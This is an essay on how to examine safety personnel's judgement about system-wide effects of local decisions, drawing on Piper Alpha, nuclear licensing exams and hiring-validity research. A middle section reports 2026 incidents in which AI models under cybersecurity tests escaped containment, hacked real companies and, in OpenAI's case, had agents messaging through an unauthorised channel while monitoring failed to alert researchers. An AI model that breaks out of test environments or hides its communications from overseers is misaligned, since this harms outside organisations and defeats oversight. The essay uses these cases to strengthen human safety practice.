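# Testing whether safety staff can judge the system-wide consequences of local decisions

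## Systems-level judgement and what it takes to test it

Safety personnel are the people whose decisions keep a hazardous system safe: control-room operators, shift supervisors, safety engineers, auditors, evaluators, and the managers who approve a restart or a release. Most of their decisions are local, meaning that one person or team makes them within its own remit and with the information available there, but the effects often appear elsewhere and later. Systems-level judgement is the ability to foresee and weigh how a local decision will affect the rest of the system, including delayed effects and effects on other people's safeguards, and to act on that assessment. Employers and regulators in nuclear power, offshore oil, medicine and aviation examine their staff with multiple-choice papers, written scenarios, oral boards and simulators, but it is unclear whether these examinations measure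 systems-level judgement. Organisations that build or evaluate AI systems now have to choose people for similar work.

### Two platforms that kept producing

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. It was the hub of a pipeline network that included two other production platforms, Claymore and Tartan. Occidental operated Piper Alpha and Claymore, and Texaco operated Tartan. At about 22.00 on 6 July 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha was bringing a pump back into service when light liquid hydrocarbon leaked from its pipework and exploded. The explosion and the fires that followed killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, held a public inquiry that sat for 180 days, and nearly every later account derives from his report of November 1990.

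*Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of the Cullen report by CCPS, an American industry body for process safety, says that the managers on the other platforms knew of a problem on Piper Alpha but not how severe it was, and assumed that someone would tell them to shut down if necessary. By shortly before 22.20, the managers of Claymore and Tartan both knew that there had been an explosion and that a fire was burning. Both decided to keep producing and wait for orders from Aberdeen. But the explosion had cut Piper Alpha's communications, so the people on board, who had the most reason to ask for a shutdown, could not do so. Tartan began shutting down oil production at about 22.40 and Claymore at about 23.00, according to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* (2018).

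Continued production on Tartan and Claymore fed the fire on Piper Alpha. Tartan's oil flowed to Claymore, and the combined stream met Piper Alpha's oil at a Y-shaped junction on the way to a terminal at Flotta, in Orkney. An emergency valve on Piper Alpha's export line should have sealed the platform off from that junction, but it seems not to have closed tightly. Because the other two platforms were still pumping, oil flowed backwards through the valve and out of the broken pipe on Piper Alpha. It flooded one floor and spilled to the one below, where it burned in a pool right against the high-pressure gas lines. The line from Tartan burst at about 22.20 and released gas at some three tonnes a second. Two more gas lines burst at about 22.50 and 23.20.

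The two managers bear less responsibility for the loss of Piper Alpha than the bare story suggests. Macleod and Richardson think that venting the gas lines earlier would almost certainly not have averted the disaster, because the lines held far too much gas, but that shutting the oil lines probably would have made a difference. However, they regard the platform as doomed once the first gas line had burst, and the two managers had only just learned of the fire at that moment. To save the structure, a shutdown would have had to start within minutes of the first explosion, on very little information. A shutdown at 22.20 might still have weakened the pool fire before the other two gas lines burst. That would have mattered a good deal, because many men were still on board, even if it came too late to save the platform.

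### What the judgement consists of

Both managers presumably knew where their oil went. They also needed to consider that Piper Alpha's valve might not have closed, in which case their oil might be flowing to the fire. This requires knowing the pipeline layout and how the valve works, but many people could know both and still not doubt a safeguard that belongs to somebody else, or connect that doubt to their own pumps.

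General intelligence surely helps, but it does not fully account for this ability either. The inference is easy when the junction, the valve and the fire are set out in a paragraph, as they are above. It is harder to think of the question while one's own platform is running normally. *Practical Emergency Management* (Larken, 1995) describes what gets in the way. Larken, a retired rear admiral who trained offshore managers in emergency command, repeatedly saw capable people under pressure fall back into the details of damage control and counting personnel when they should have been looking ahead. This is one practitioner's experience, and he ran a firm that sold the training, so it carries limited weight, but it does at least point to a failure that an intelligence test would miss. Data are needed to show how much of the ability remains after allowing for general intelligence.

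Following rules is also different from systems-level judgement. Many of the crew on Piper Alpha gathered in the accommodation block and waited for instructions, as they had been trained to do, and 81 people died there. Larken expects serious emergencies to move outside the prescribed procedures very soon, and CCPS records that no one had trained the platform managers for an emergency of this kind on another platform. If a standing rule had required them to stop the oil whenever a connected platform was on fire, the managers of Claymore and Tartan would have needed to do little more than obey it. A good rule records a judgement someone has already made, so where one exists, an examiner can simply check that the candidate knows it and follows it.

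That leaves courage, the willingness to stop work when production, colleagues or superiors push against it. Because the definition includes acting, a manager who sees the danger and does nothing has also failed. But a person who stops at every alarm shows courage without foresight, and a cautious choice in one place can remove protection from another. This happened with the fire pumps on Piper Alpha. They drew in seawater, so the practice on board was to switch them from automatic to manual whenever divers were in the water, to keep a pump from starting and sucking a diver towards the intake. Divers were in the water so often that the pumps were on manual most of the time. An audit in 1983 had recommended ending the practice, and other platforms switched to manual only when divers worked close to the inlets. On the night of the disaster, smoke and flames kept everyone from reaching the pumps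 to start them by hand. Water might have cooled the gas lines and given people more time, but it might also have done little, since tests that May had found about half the sprinkler heads blocked in the module where the fires were worst.

The two managers also show how hard it is to tell these qualities apart from outside. Both waited for orders. A manager might wait because he never thought of the reverse flow, or because he thought of it but did not feel entitled to stop his own platform's production without an order from shore. The first problem calls for better judgement and the second for written authority, but a test that records only whether the candidate pressed the button cannot distinguish them.

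### Reasonable decisions that combine badly

The night shift restarted the spare pump for reasons that seemed sound to them. The other pump had tripped at about 21.45, and Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, a web page on the disaster, notes that without either pump all three platforms would have had to stop. The operators knew that the spare pump was out for maintenance and that the work on it had not begun. They did not know that another team, working one floor up under a separate permit, had removed the pump's pressure relief valve and left a loosely fitted cover in its place. The two permits did not refer to each other. Macleod and Richardson judge that, given what the operators knew, considering a restart was not unreasonable.

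Accident researchers find this pattern so often that many look for causes in how decisions interact, and are least interested in the last mistake before the explosion. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's *Learning from the Piper Alpha accident* (1993) traces the fire to an accumulation of errors and questionable decisions, most of them rooted in the organisation's structure, procedures and culture. In a later talk on accidents, Cullen called it essential to find the factors underlying an event as well as what triggered it.

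Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave the best-known account of how such factors build up in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured day-to-day work as moving within a space with three edges. The operation loses money past the first edge, staff have more work than they can manage past the second, and an accident happens past the third. Management pushes work away from the financial edge, and staff move it away from overload by finding easier ways of doing things. Both pressures drive work towards the accident edge. People feel these pressures every day but get little warning that an accident is near. Layers of protection make this worse, because a breach of one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. How close one team can safely go to the accident edge also depends on how much protection other teams have already given up.

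The handling of permits on Piper Alpha closely fits this pattern. The written procedure required maintenance and operations staff to meet at the end of a shift, inspect the work site and sign off the permit together. Both groups were busy with handovers then, so maintenance staff took to signing alone and leaving the permit in the control room or the safety office. This saved a few minutes each time and, as far as anyone could see, did no harm. To judge drift, staff therefore have to ask how a shortcut reduces other people's protection while all the evidence they can see suggests that it works.

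In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a control problem. Someone or something has to enforce a set of constraints, and an accident is a failure to enforce them, which can happen even if no part breaks. Anyone who controls a process needs a goal, a way to act, feedback, and a mental model of the state the process is in. Accidents often happen when that model doesn't match the real state. At Piper Alpha, the constraint would be that no oil flows towards a burning platform. The leaking valve failed to enforce it. The managers of Claymore and Tartan could have enforced it by stopping their pumps, but their mental model assumed that someone would call if help was needed, and the explosion had wrecked the means of calling. On Leveson's account, a test should examine whether candidates ask where their picture of the system comes from and what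 they would be hearing if it were wrong.

An older view places less of the responsibility on individuals. Tombs (1990) draws on the British sociologist Barry Turner's idea that disasters arise when relevant information does not reach people with the power to act, in time and in a form they can use. If that is the main problem, choosing better judges will not fix it, and an organisation should spend its money on communications first. A written test scenario that gives the candidate every relevant fact in its opening paragraph also leaves out the step that failed in 1988, which was getting the information to people who could act on it.

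### Answer keys written after the event

A serious objection to all of these accounts is that their writers knew the outcome. After a fire, it is easy to pick out the valve, the junction and the twenty minutes of silence, and to leave out the many evenings when a neighbouring platform had trouble and production rightly continued. Energy Voice reports a warning from Cullen that people in charge of safety can find a harmless explanation attractive when they are really looking at signs of danger. That is true, but the harmless explanation is usually correct, and investigators can identify "signs of danger" with confidence only afterwards.

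Knowing the outcome can also bias experts' judgements. In a 1991 study, Robert Caplan and colleagues gave 112 anaesthetists case histories in matched versions that differed only in whether the patient's harm was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent.

A test's answer key is an expert judgement of the same kind, and many scenarios are based on accident reports. If the experts who write the key know how the accident happened, for example that a valve leaked, candidates can gain marks by guessing that the scenario ends in a leak. Candidates quickly learn to expect an accident in every scenario. Examiners can guard against this by stopping the scenario at the moment of decision and giving the experts only the information that the person on the spot had. They should also include cases in which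 carrying on was right and cases in which a sound decision turned out badly. If experts who do not know the ending still disagree, the scenario has no single best answer, and the examiners should either record that in the key or drop the scenario.

On whether the case against the two managers survives this treatment, I would mostly argue equally for and against them, but the calculation itself is clear.

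More exactly, it survives in part. At 22.20 a manager needed only to think it possible that Piper Alpha's valve had leaked, and to compare some hours of lost production with the chance of feeding a fire on a platform with more than two hundred people aboard. Even a small chance favours stopping. But shutdowns lead to restarts, which carry their own hazards, as Piper Alpha's pump had just shown. An examiner could defend "stop the oil now" in an answer key on those grounds, without reference to what happened next, but could not defend marking a candidate down for failing to predict the reverse flow.

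### What a score can and cannot mean

A test's construct is the quality it is meant to measure, here systems-level judgement. The score may or may not track it. Reliability is how far scores would repeat with other cases, other examiners or another occasion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Validity is how far evidence supports the meaning and use that people give to the score, so it depends on the use as well as the test. An exam on valves may be valid for deciding who maintains valves but not for deciding who runs a platform. The criterion is the later outcome used to check the test, such as supervisors' ratings or disciplinary action.

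A test can be very reliable and still measure the wrong thing. In an invented example, five candidates sit a 40-mark paper on valves and permits in March and an equivalent paper in April. Trained assessors later rate how each candidate handles trouble on connected installations.

| Candidate | March paper (of 40) | April paper (of 40) | Later rating (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 37 | 4 |
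| B | 34 | 35 | 7 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| D | 26 | 27 | 7 |
| E | 22 | 21 | 4 |

The two papers correlate at 0.99, which almost any examining board would be glad to report. The March paper and the later rating correlate at exactly zero. An employer who promoted A and B on their marks would get one good judge and one poor one, and would pass over D, who was as good as B. A real study would need far more than five people, and real correlations are seldom this clear-cut, but nobody could have detected the problem from the 0.99 correlation.

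Unreliable measurement limits the correlation between a test and its criterion. Leaving aside chance in the sample, that correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the test has a reliability of 0.8 and supervisors' ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the maximum is √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63, even if the test captures the construct perfectly. Weak correlations in this field may therefore reflect poor ratings as well as poor tests. An averted disaster, the outcome that matters most, is too rare and too hard to observe to serve as a criterion.

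Someone choosing a test has three questions to answer. Does the test require candidates to look beyond the local task, without a prompt that gives the answer away? Can examiners score it consistently, so that a candidate's mark doesn't depend on who is examining? And does the score predict anything that a knowledge test does not (psychologists call this incremental validity)? A simulator that ranks candidates exactly as the valve paper does may still be good training, but as a test it gives the employer no new information.

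## Deciding what a candidate must do to show it

Before choosing between a written exam, an interview and a simulator, an employer has to decide what a candidate with systems-level judgement would visibly do. Each behaviour should be specific enough that two examiners can both see whether it happened, such as "asks which other teams use this network before agreeing to change it" rather than "understands how the parts interact". Employers can write such descriptions by studying the job, interviewing people who do it well, and reading reports of decisions that went wrong.

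### Finding the decisions in a job

A job analysis is a systematic description of what people in a job do, what information and authority they have, and what depends on their work. The analyst usually reads procedures, watches people work and interviews them, then lists their tasks and asks job holders to rate each one for frequency and importance. The highest-rated tasks go into the examination.

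Ranking tasks by frequency and importance tends to miss the decisions that matter here. Someone who leads safety evaluations of AI models spends most of the week choosing tests, reading results and writing them up. Approving changes to the network on which the tests run might take ten minutes a month, so it ranks at the bottom by frequency. It may also rank low on importance, because the people who suffer from a bad approval work elsewhere and nobody asked them. An analyst can correct for this by asking whoever receives the output of each task what they assume about it, and what they would do differently if that assumption were false. If the monitoring staff answer that they ignore certain alerts because they believe the network is sealed, the approval task belongs near the top of the list.

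To learn how capable people handle such a decision, the analyst can use the critical decision method, a form of interview about real hard cases. Gary Klein, an American psychologist, and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s, partly through interviews with fire commanders. The interviewer asks an experienced person for a case in which her own judgement changed what happened, and they go through it several times:

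1. She tells the story from start to finish without interruption.
2. The interviewer tells it back to her. Together they fix a timeline and mark each point where she made a choice, or where a sensible colleague might have chosen differently.
3. At each point the interviewer asks what she saw or heard, what she was trying to achieve, what she did not know, which other options she considered and whether an earlier case came to mind.
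4. The interviewer changes the facts. What if nobody had answered the phone? What would a newcomer have missed?

The expert's answers about what she noticed and did not know become descriptions of strong performance, and the newcomer's mistakes become descriptions of weak performance. But hindsight distorts these accounts too, and an expert cannot report a consequence she never heard about. The interviewer should ask about uneventful cases as well as bad ones, and also interview someone affected by the same decision. A handful of interviews can give examiners good questions, but only candidates' later performance can show whether the answers separate good staff from poor ones.

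### Reading the 2026 incidents for decisions

Incident reports describe cases that no single interviewee saw in full. AI companies published several in the summer of 2026, after models under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations. An examiner reading such a report should pay much more attention to people's decisions than to the models' behaviour, and mark every place where a person chose, approved, assumed or left something unchecked. For each one, the examiner should note what that person knew at the time, who relied on the choice and which check would have exposed a mistake.

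On 30 July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had got into real organisations' systems. Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several AI companies, provided the test environment. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but it did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew the model had access. Anthropic relied on Irregular's set-up, the model acted on Anthropic's instructions, and organisations that had never heard of the test depended on both. Anthropic accepts that checking every internet path before the runs and monitoring the logs during them would have helped to expose the problem sooner. A month later, in *Improving our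 alignment and security efforts* (2026), it added that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

Irregular's engineers had also made an earlier decision that looked harmless. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, they invented a company for the model to attack and checked that no real company or website had the same name, but they missed a little-known domain. Irregular now wants to repeat this check before each run, since people constantly register new domains, and to agree with its customers on a written record of each test's set-up and assumptions. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation round, so the people doing these checks will be in a hurry.

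Google had a similar case. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* describes a test in May that was supposed to be isolated, with an invented target that shared its name with a real company. Irregular told Google about the breaches only in late July. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment Configuration and Evidence* (2026) notes that Meta has confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator caused its own incident. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) identifies that evaluator as Irregular. These incidents are not independent confirmations of a general weakness. Irregular traces its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three different scenarios, so the two accounts do not fully agree.

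Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google at first saw no need to publish, because the breaches had done no harm. That was also a local decision with effects elsewhere. Anthropic began searching its own records only because OpenAI had published an incident.

The OpenAI case is the most useful to an examiner because staff received warnings and had to decide what to do about them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes what happened. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test in which AI agents were exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, the security team closed the weaknesses it had found, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Between 11 and 13 July,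 the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents.

A different team at OpenAI had seen both the messages and forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response did not know that the message channel existed or understand what it meant. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the monitoring systems also did not warn the researchers running the evaluation.

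Letting the run continue on 27 June may have been reasonable given what the on-call staff knew. A model in a hacking test is supposed to attack things, and Irregular finds that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what such a model legitimately does. But the staff could have asked whether anyone had seen this behaviour before. An examiner should score whether a candidate asks that question, and needs the May observation on file to answer it. The decision to resume raises another question, which is what had to be true, besides the repair being done, before the tests restarted. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), since published by the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, includes verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work among its ten voluntary practices.

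OpenAI has also turned part of the June decision into a rule. It expects the staff who receive an alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An examiner can save the harder questions for cases the rule does not settle.

These reports are imperfect raw material. The companies mostly wrote them about themselves, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) records that OpenAI was already facing a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, carried out an outside review, but Forlini notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the June alert. Explanations also change, and an examiner who wrote an answer key in July would have had to revise it twice by the autumn. In July Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational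 failure than to a fault in the models' values and conduct. By the end of August it was blaming both. Anthropic later disclosed that it had also found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

### The isolation request: a constructed example

The following case is invented, and later sections use it again.

An AI company has hired a contractor to test how well an unreleased model can break into computers. The tests run on a network with no connection to the internet. On Tuesday morning, the contractor's engineer writes to the company's evaluation lead, who can approve changes to the test settings. The engineer asks her to relax the isolation for two days because it is breaking a tool the contractor needs. The results are due on Friday.

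The candidate plays the evaluation lead and receives only that message. The examiner holds further facts and gives them out when the candidate asks a question that would uncover them:

- The tool has to contact its maker's server once a day to confirm its licence. An offline licence exists, but it would not arrive until Thursday and the results would slip to Monday.
- A second team starts its own tests on the same network on Wednesday. It has switched off one of its safeguards because the network is sealed.
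- The monitoring staff treat any sign of outside traffic from this network as a sensor fault.
- The instructions given to the model tell it that it has no internet access.
- A committee meets on Friday to decide whether to release the model.

Examiners can give 0, 1 or 2 marks for weak, adequate or strong performance on each of seven parts.

| Part of the answer | Weak (0) | Adequate (1) | Strong (2) |
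|---|---|---|---|
| Who else relies on the isolation | Names nobody, or only "stakeholders" | Finds another team that uses the network | Also explains what that team will get wrong if nobody tells it |
| What could happen outside the test | Mentions "security risk" | Sees that the model could reach real computers | Explains why this model, doing this task, might attack an outsider who may never notice |
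| What appears only later | Takes two quiet days as proof of safety | Plans to review the logs afterwards | Names an effect that could outlast the two days, and who will look for it and when |
| What is unknown | Accepts the engineer's account | Asks which connection the tool needs | Separates what the contractor has tested from what it assumes, and says which answer would change the decision |
| Whom to ask | Decides alone, or hands the whole matter upwards | Consults her own security staff | Takes each question to someone who can answer it, and says what happens if no reply comes |
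| What would make the change reversible | "We can switch it back on" | Sets an end time and a narrower opening | Also names who closes it and who tests that it is closed, and says what closing it cannot undo |
| The cost of refusing | Treats refusal as free | Mentions the delay | Says what the committee would lack on Friday, and proposes another way to get it |

The facts about who relies on the isolation are easy to understand, but it is hard to think of asking for them. The second team's reliance is the most obvious to discover. Fewer candidates will see that the model also relies on the isolation, because its instructions describe the network as isolated and will become false when it opens. Anthropic now recommends that evaluators tell the model not to use the internet, since that order still applies if the network opens.

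Two days without an incident would prove very little. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. If runs are independent, a trial of 1,000 runs at that rate has less than a 10 per cent chance of showing the fault even once (1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095). Victims may not report an incident either. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its disclosure had noticed nothing.

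Restoring the network's isolation on Thursday does not retrieve a password that leaked on Wednesday, or show which results came from the altered network. The SC Media column *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends recording which version ran, with what configuration, who approved it and what changed, as software teams do when they change a live system. A candidate who asks for that record has considered what a colleague who discovers a fault three months later would need.

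Refusing internet access should be marked separately because isolation has drawbacks. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, since real attackers have it, and a test without it can make a dangerous model look safe. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave its agents access for this reason, and in a few runs they acted against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened control of internet access, added real-time monitoring and then resumed most of its work. A candidate who always refuses access would never face the institute's problem of how to allow it safely.

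A candidate can also seek approval instead of thinking. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in National Law Review, summarises the American guidance as requiring structured risk assessments, with work starting or resuming only when leadership is satisfied. A candidate who passed the engineer's message upwards would follow that guidance but leave somebody else to find the second team.

The candidate must finish with a decision and say who will do what, but the decision earns no marks by itself, because a flat refusal might come from careful reasoning or from habit. To tell these apart, examiners can run a second version with the same opening message, in which the contractor only wants to install the tool, no model will run during the two days, and the contractor will rebuild and test the network before the next run. Approval is sound in this version if the candidate establishes those facts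 and warns the second team to wait. A candidate who refuses both requests in the same words is probably refusing out of habit.

### How scoring lists go wrong

Examiners often write criteria so general that any fluent speaker passes. Suppose the criteria are "considers stakeholders", "assesses risk" and "plans for monitoring". A candidate can meet all three by saying that she would consult everyone affected, take a proportionate view of the risk, keep the situation under close review and document her decision, without having found out anything about the network. She could give the same answer to a request to prop open a fire door. Examiners can therefore test each sentence of an answer by applying it to a different case, and give no credit if it still works. To score on reliance, the candidate has to name somebody and say what they will do because they believe the network is sealed.

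The opposite mistake usually comes from copying an incident report too closely. An examiner who has just read about Irregular might give a mark for checking whether the invented target shares its name with a real website. Candidates who have read the same report will mention this and most others won't, whatever their judgement, so the mark tests memory. A similar problem arises when the examiner accepts only the second team as an answer and gives no marks to a candidate who works out that the monitoring staff would dismiss a real alarm. The mark then depends on luck in guessing what the examiner had in mind.

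The marking guide should therefore describe the relationship that earns the mark, in this case "someone who acts differently because they think the network is sealed", and give the second team and the monitoring staff as examples. It also needs a rule for good answers that nobody foresaw. For example, two examiners could agree on the mark and then add the answer to the guide.

Examiners can catch both mistakes with a small trial before they use the list to score candidates. They give the case to three groups: experienced evaluation leads who have not studied the 2026 reports, people who have studied the reports but never done the job, and articulate people who know neither. The list is too specific if the people who studied the reports outscore the evaluation leads. If the articulate outsiders do about as well as the evaluation leads, either the list is too general or the case requires no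 knowledge of the work.

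## Knowledge tests and what they predict

An examiner who uses a case like the isolation request has to sit down with each candidate in turn, whereas a hundred candidates can take a knowledge test in one morning. A knowledge test covers facts, rules and technical principles, and its answers are fixed in advance. In the United States, a passing score on such a test is typically a core requirement for a professional licence, according to *Job Knowledge Tests*, a guidance page from the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The examination for nuclear reactor operators is a useful example because the regulator publishes the results and checks its own questions for faults.

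### The written paper for reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators, who work the controls, and senior reactor operators, who direct them. Both must pass an operating test and a written examination. According to NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results*, reactor operators must answer at least 60 of 75 written questions correctly (80 per cent). Senior operators must answer at least 80 of 100 correctly, including at least 18 of the 25 questions specific to their grade, where the pass mark is 70 per cent.

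Examination writers draw topics at random from a catalogue of short statements about what an operator of a given type of reactor should know or be able to do, according to NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024), which covers the first two years under a revised examination standard. They draw within each tier of the examination, such as Tier 2 for plant systems and Tier 4 for reactor theory and thermodynamics, and then write a question for each statement. Six questions always come from Tier 4. The Tier 2 draw sometimes adds a statement about a component, such as a valve or a sensor, so the average examination has 6.8 questions on reactor theory, thermodynamics and components. The writers can reject a statement and draw again if it won't yield a question that bears on an operator's work and is harder than the lowest level of difficulty.

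Drawing questions at random keeps writers from filling the exam with their favourite subjects and makes the mark a fair estimate of how much of the catalogue a candidate knows. But the estimate covers only what is in the catalogue. Its compilers can list the connections between two plant systems, but not a shortcut that the maintenance team started taking last month, like the one that weakened the permit system on Piper Alpha.

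The pass mark also lets candidates make up for weak answers on one topic with strong answers on another. A reactor operator who got all six theory questions wrong and everything else right would score 92 per cent. Senior operators cannot make up for a poor score on the 25 questions for their grade in this way, because those questions have a separate pass mark.

Until September 2021, the NRC tested the fundamentals in a separate exam. After a formal staff dissent about dropping that exam, the NRC agreed to track applicants' scores on the fundamentals questions in the new one. Between April 2022 and September 2023, 625 applicants across 56 examinations got an average of 87.5 per cent of these questions right. About one in nine scored below 70 per cent. Applicants who had also taken the old exam averaged 88 per cent and the others 86, a difference that could be due to chance.

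These figures describe the 625 applicants as a group but are very weak evidence about any one of them. Each applicant answered about seven questions, so a single answer changes a score by some 15 percentage points. If every applicant had an 87.5 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 13 points, close to the actual 14.

The NRC also audited 96 fundamentals questions from 14 examinations and found flaws in nine. In one of these, candidates had to predict what the control room would display if the circuit of a thermocouple (a temperature sensor) broke. The writers had taken the question from the old question bank, and it assumed a simplified circuit from a student guide. The plant's thermocouples have a more complex circuit and respond differently, so the question could reward candidates who remembered the guide over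 those who knew the plant. The examiners learned of the problem only from comments after the examination.

Another flawed question stated that the pressure margin at a pump's inlet was falling, although no instrument in the control room shows that margin. Such a question may be factually correct, but it gives candidates information that an operator would have to work out or go and find. The NRC also found flaws in other parts of the papers but still judged the audited examinations valid for licensing.

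Since 2007, applicants have failed the written test more often than the operating test. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, some candidates passed the simulator test but failed the written one. In recent years, about 90 per cent of reactor operators have passed overall, while 98 to 100 per cent have passed the operating test. Most of those who fail therefore fail the written test, but that alone does not show that the right people are failing.

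The NRC looked for signs of weak fundamentals at working plants. Of the 1,169 findings its inspectors recorded from 2021 to 2023, it classed 19 as training problems and traced none to weak fundamentals. This is thin evidence, because the NRC also concluded that its inspectors needed training and new guidance to recognise such weaknesses.

One event in December 2022 did involve fundamentals. During a reactor start-up, control-room operators withdrew the control rods too far, and the start-up rate exceeded the limit in the plant's procedure. The NRC linked parts of the event to statements about reactor physics in its catalogue. The company that ran the plant said the direct cause was that the operators had not monitored a range of indicators or decided which readings were critical. The operators were licensed, so they had passed examinations on reactor theory. They may have forgotten the theory,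 or they may have known it but not been watching the right instruments.

### What the hiring studies found

To find out whether people with higher test scores do better work, a researcher needs many people's scores and a record of how each later performed. Psychologists who study hiring have gathered such data for more than a century. They express the result as a validity coefficient, the correlation between test scores and later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor.

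Schmidt and Hunter summarised 85 years of research on how well 19 hiring methods predict job performance in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), and later authors have cited their figures thousands of times. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the figures in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) and found most of them too high. The same team revised two of its estimates in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023).

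| Method | What the candidate does | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | 2023 revision | Low end of the 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Answers set questions, scored in a set way | 0.51 | 0.42 | – | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | Answers questions on the content of the job | 0.48 | 0.40 | – | 0.23 |
| Work sample | Carries out a piece of the job | 0.54 | 0.33 | – | 0.21 |
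| Cognitive ability test | Solves general reasoning problems | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Assessment centre | Does several exercises in front of trained assessors | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Situational judgement test (best response) | Says what one should do in a described situation | – | 0.26 | – | 0.13 |
| Situational judgement test (own behaviour) | Says what he or she would do | – | 0.26 | – | 0.11 |

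Average validities hide large differences between workplaces, so the low end of the range matters. About one workplace in ten should expect a validity below it. For structured interviews, the middle 80 per cent of workplaces range from 0.18 to 0.66, so a poorly built interview can easily have lower validity than a decent knowledge test.

A validity of 0.40 is useful but modest. Suppose an employer takes two applicants at random and hires the one with the higher score. If scores and performance both follow a normal curve, the employer picks the better performer about 63 times in 100, against 50 for a coin toss.

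The estimates for knowledge tests rest on less data than one might expect. Sackett and colleagues trace the 1998 figure to a 1972 technical report on jobs in the petroleum industry. They replaced it with an estimate from a 1993 analysis of 164 studies, only 59 of which used a test written for the job in question. In those 59, the raw correlation with performance averaged 0.31, or 0.40 after adjustment for unreliable ratings. Across all 164 studies, the raw correlation was 0.22. Some of the other 105 studies used tests with no obvious connection to the work, such as a mechanical aptitude test for stenographers.

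The conference paper *What Do We Know About Job Knowledge Tests?* (Van Iddekinge, Krivacek and colleagues, 2025) updates this evidence with 87 samples. The average validity for job performance was 0.30, lower than the 0.40 in the table. Validity was 0.36 for tests written for a specific job and 0.21 for tests written for a whole occupation. It was 0.47 for tests that employers used to hire or promote people and 0.21 for tests used for professional certification.

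The NRC paper has features of both the stronger and the weaker group. It is written for one plant, which should help, but the NRC uses it for licensing, which is much closer to certification than to hiring. If 0.21 is the better guide, an employer who chose the higher-scoring of two operators would pick the better performer about 57 times in 100. The low figure for certification may be partly an artefact, though, because people who fail a compulsory certificate usually never enter the job and so never get a performance rating.

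### The dispute over range restriction

Psychologists call this problem range restriction. The people in a study differ less on the test than the original applicants did. In a study of licensed reactor operators, every written mark would be 80 per cent or more. Among people with similar marks, most differences in performance come from other causes, so the correlation between marks and performance shrinks even if the test has kept out candidates who would have done the job badly.

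Researchers can correct for this if they know how much the spread has shrunk. Let *U* be the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people in the study, and let *r* be the correlation in the study. When the employer chose people on that test alone, the corrected correlation is

*U r* / √(1 + (*U*² − 1) *r*²)

Schmidt and Hunter's old figure of 0.51 for cognitive ability came about roughly as follows. The raw correlation was 0.28, and adjusting for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings raised it to 0.36. With a *U* of 1.5, the formula then gives about 0.50.

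Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but dispute the values of *U* used in it. Calculating *U* requires knowing how widely applicants' scores varied, so researchers can do it only where applicants took the test. But about 80 per cent of validity studies test people who already have the job, and their employers had usually chosen them some other way, for example by interview. These employees' test scores vary less than applicants' scores only to the extent that the employer's method picked the same people the test would have. If an employer hired the top 30 per cent on a method that correlates at 0.5 with the test, the spread of test scores falls by only about a tenth. Earlier researchers had taken large values of *U* from the minority of studies with applicants and applied them to the rest.

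A *U* of 1.5 for the ability test behind the 0.51 would have required employers to use a nearly identical test to select a small fraction of their applicants. A later group of 264 studies from the same government testing programme gave a *U* of 1.06. Sackett and colleagues therefore made no correction for range restriction where they had no trustworthy *U*, because they judged that a small underestimate does less harm than a large overestimate.

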